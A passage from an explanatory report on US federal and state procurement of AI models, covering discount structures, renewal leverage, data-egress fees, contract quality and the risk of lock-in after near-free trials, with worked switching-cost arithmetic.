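An agency with a percentage discount still pays more when the list price rises. Suppose OpenAI's list price is $10 per million tokens and an agency with a 50 per cent discount pays $5. If OpenAI raises the list price to $15, the agency will pay $7.50. Most-favoured pricing generally means that no comparable customer gets a better price, so it doesn't protect the agency when everybody's price goes up. Bot Mutiny points out that the documents do not say which list price the discount applies to.

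Usage data matter most when a contract comes up for renewal. The supplier knows how much each agency uses its model and which offices would struggle without it. An agency without the same data can't tell whether a price is reasonable or what a different model would cost.

Reserved capacity protects urgent work in a shortage, but it brings back a fixed payment, and most offices don't need it. For rented chips, portability also depends on the fees that cloud companies charge customers to take their data out. GSA's page lists a full waiver of those fees from Microsoft and a 50% discount from Google. A waiver could save a laboratory with a very large dataset more than a slightly lower hourly price would.

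State and local governments often have weaker contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77 per cent of their provisions, while 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency and 3 per cent with cybersecurity. Counting clauses is a rough measure, since one well-written clause can protect an agency better than several vague ones. But some of the contracts run for ten years or more, so an agency may go that long without a protection it needs.

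The federation also warns about shared purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. This saves small governments a lot of work, but any mistake in the contract spreads to every government that adopts it. OneGov has the same advantage and weakness. If GSA obtains a good exit clause, every agency gets it, including small ones that could never have negotiated it alone.

### Lock-in after near-free trials

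Critics of the dollar deals expected agencies to become dependent and then pay whatever the companies asked. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, wrote in March 2026 that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", FedScoop reports. She worries more about habit than about technical barriers. Staff build up saved projects and ways of working, and moving them is so tedious that most people keep using the same tool. Taking a tool away could also push staff towards unapproved ones. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27 per cent of government professionals said they already used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

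Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, sees a precedent in the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave agencies after cyberattacks in the early 2020s. She warns that such offers have a cost later. GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in, saying that agencies can still choose their products and suppliers still compete for orders.

Habit can weaken competition even when an agency is legally free to leave. Suppose each of the 10,000 employees would lose five hours switching to another model, and an hour of their time costs $60. The switch would cost $3 million. If the agency spends $690,000 a year on tokens and a rival is 30 per cent cheaper, it would save $207,000 a year and need more than 14 years to recover the cost. Its current supplier could raise prices quite a bit before switching became worthwhile.

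So far the renewals have gone better than Tillipman feared. OpenAI and Anthropic offered large discounts and no minimum, when they could have asked for full price and long commitments. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he did not expect prices to stay at $1, but that he expected companies to justify their prices with figures on use and cost. Google may take a different approach, since a reseller's page says that Gemini customers must renew at a per-user price.

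The Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months, which is also evidence against strong lock-in. But it had decided to leave for reasons other than price and was willing to bear the cost. An ordinary agency might not go to that trouble to save a few hundred thousand dollars.

Near-free trials spread AI tools quickly and probably made staff reluctant to switch, but they have not yet allowed the companies to charge agencies more than other customers. The new terms are only a few months old and the companies are still competing hard for government users, so a better test will come when OpenAI's agreement ends in December 2028. GSA could start publishing now how many agencies change supplier and how much they pay before and after.

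Agents could weaken or strengthen lock-in. If the agency's bill rose to $4.69 million, a 30 per cent saving would repay the $3 million cost of switching in about two years, giving the agency much more reason to consider other suppliers. But agents depend on instructions, software connections and tests that engineers have adjusted for one model, and rebuilding those could cost more than retraining staff. A shared platform such as USAi, which already offers several companies' models, would make it easier to try the same agent on a rival's model before the contract runs out.
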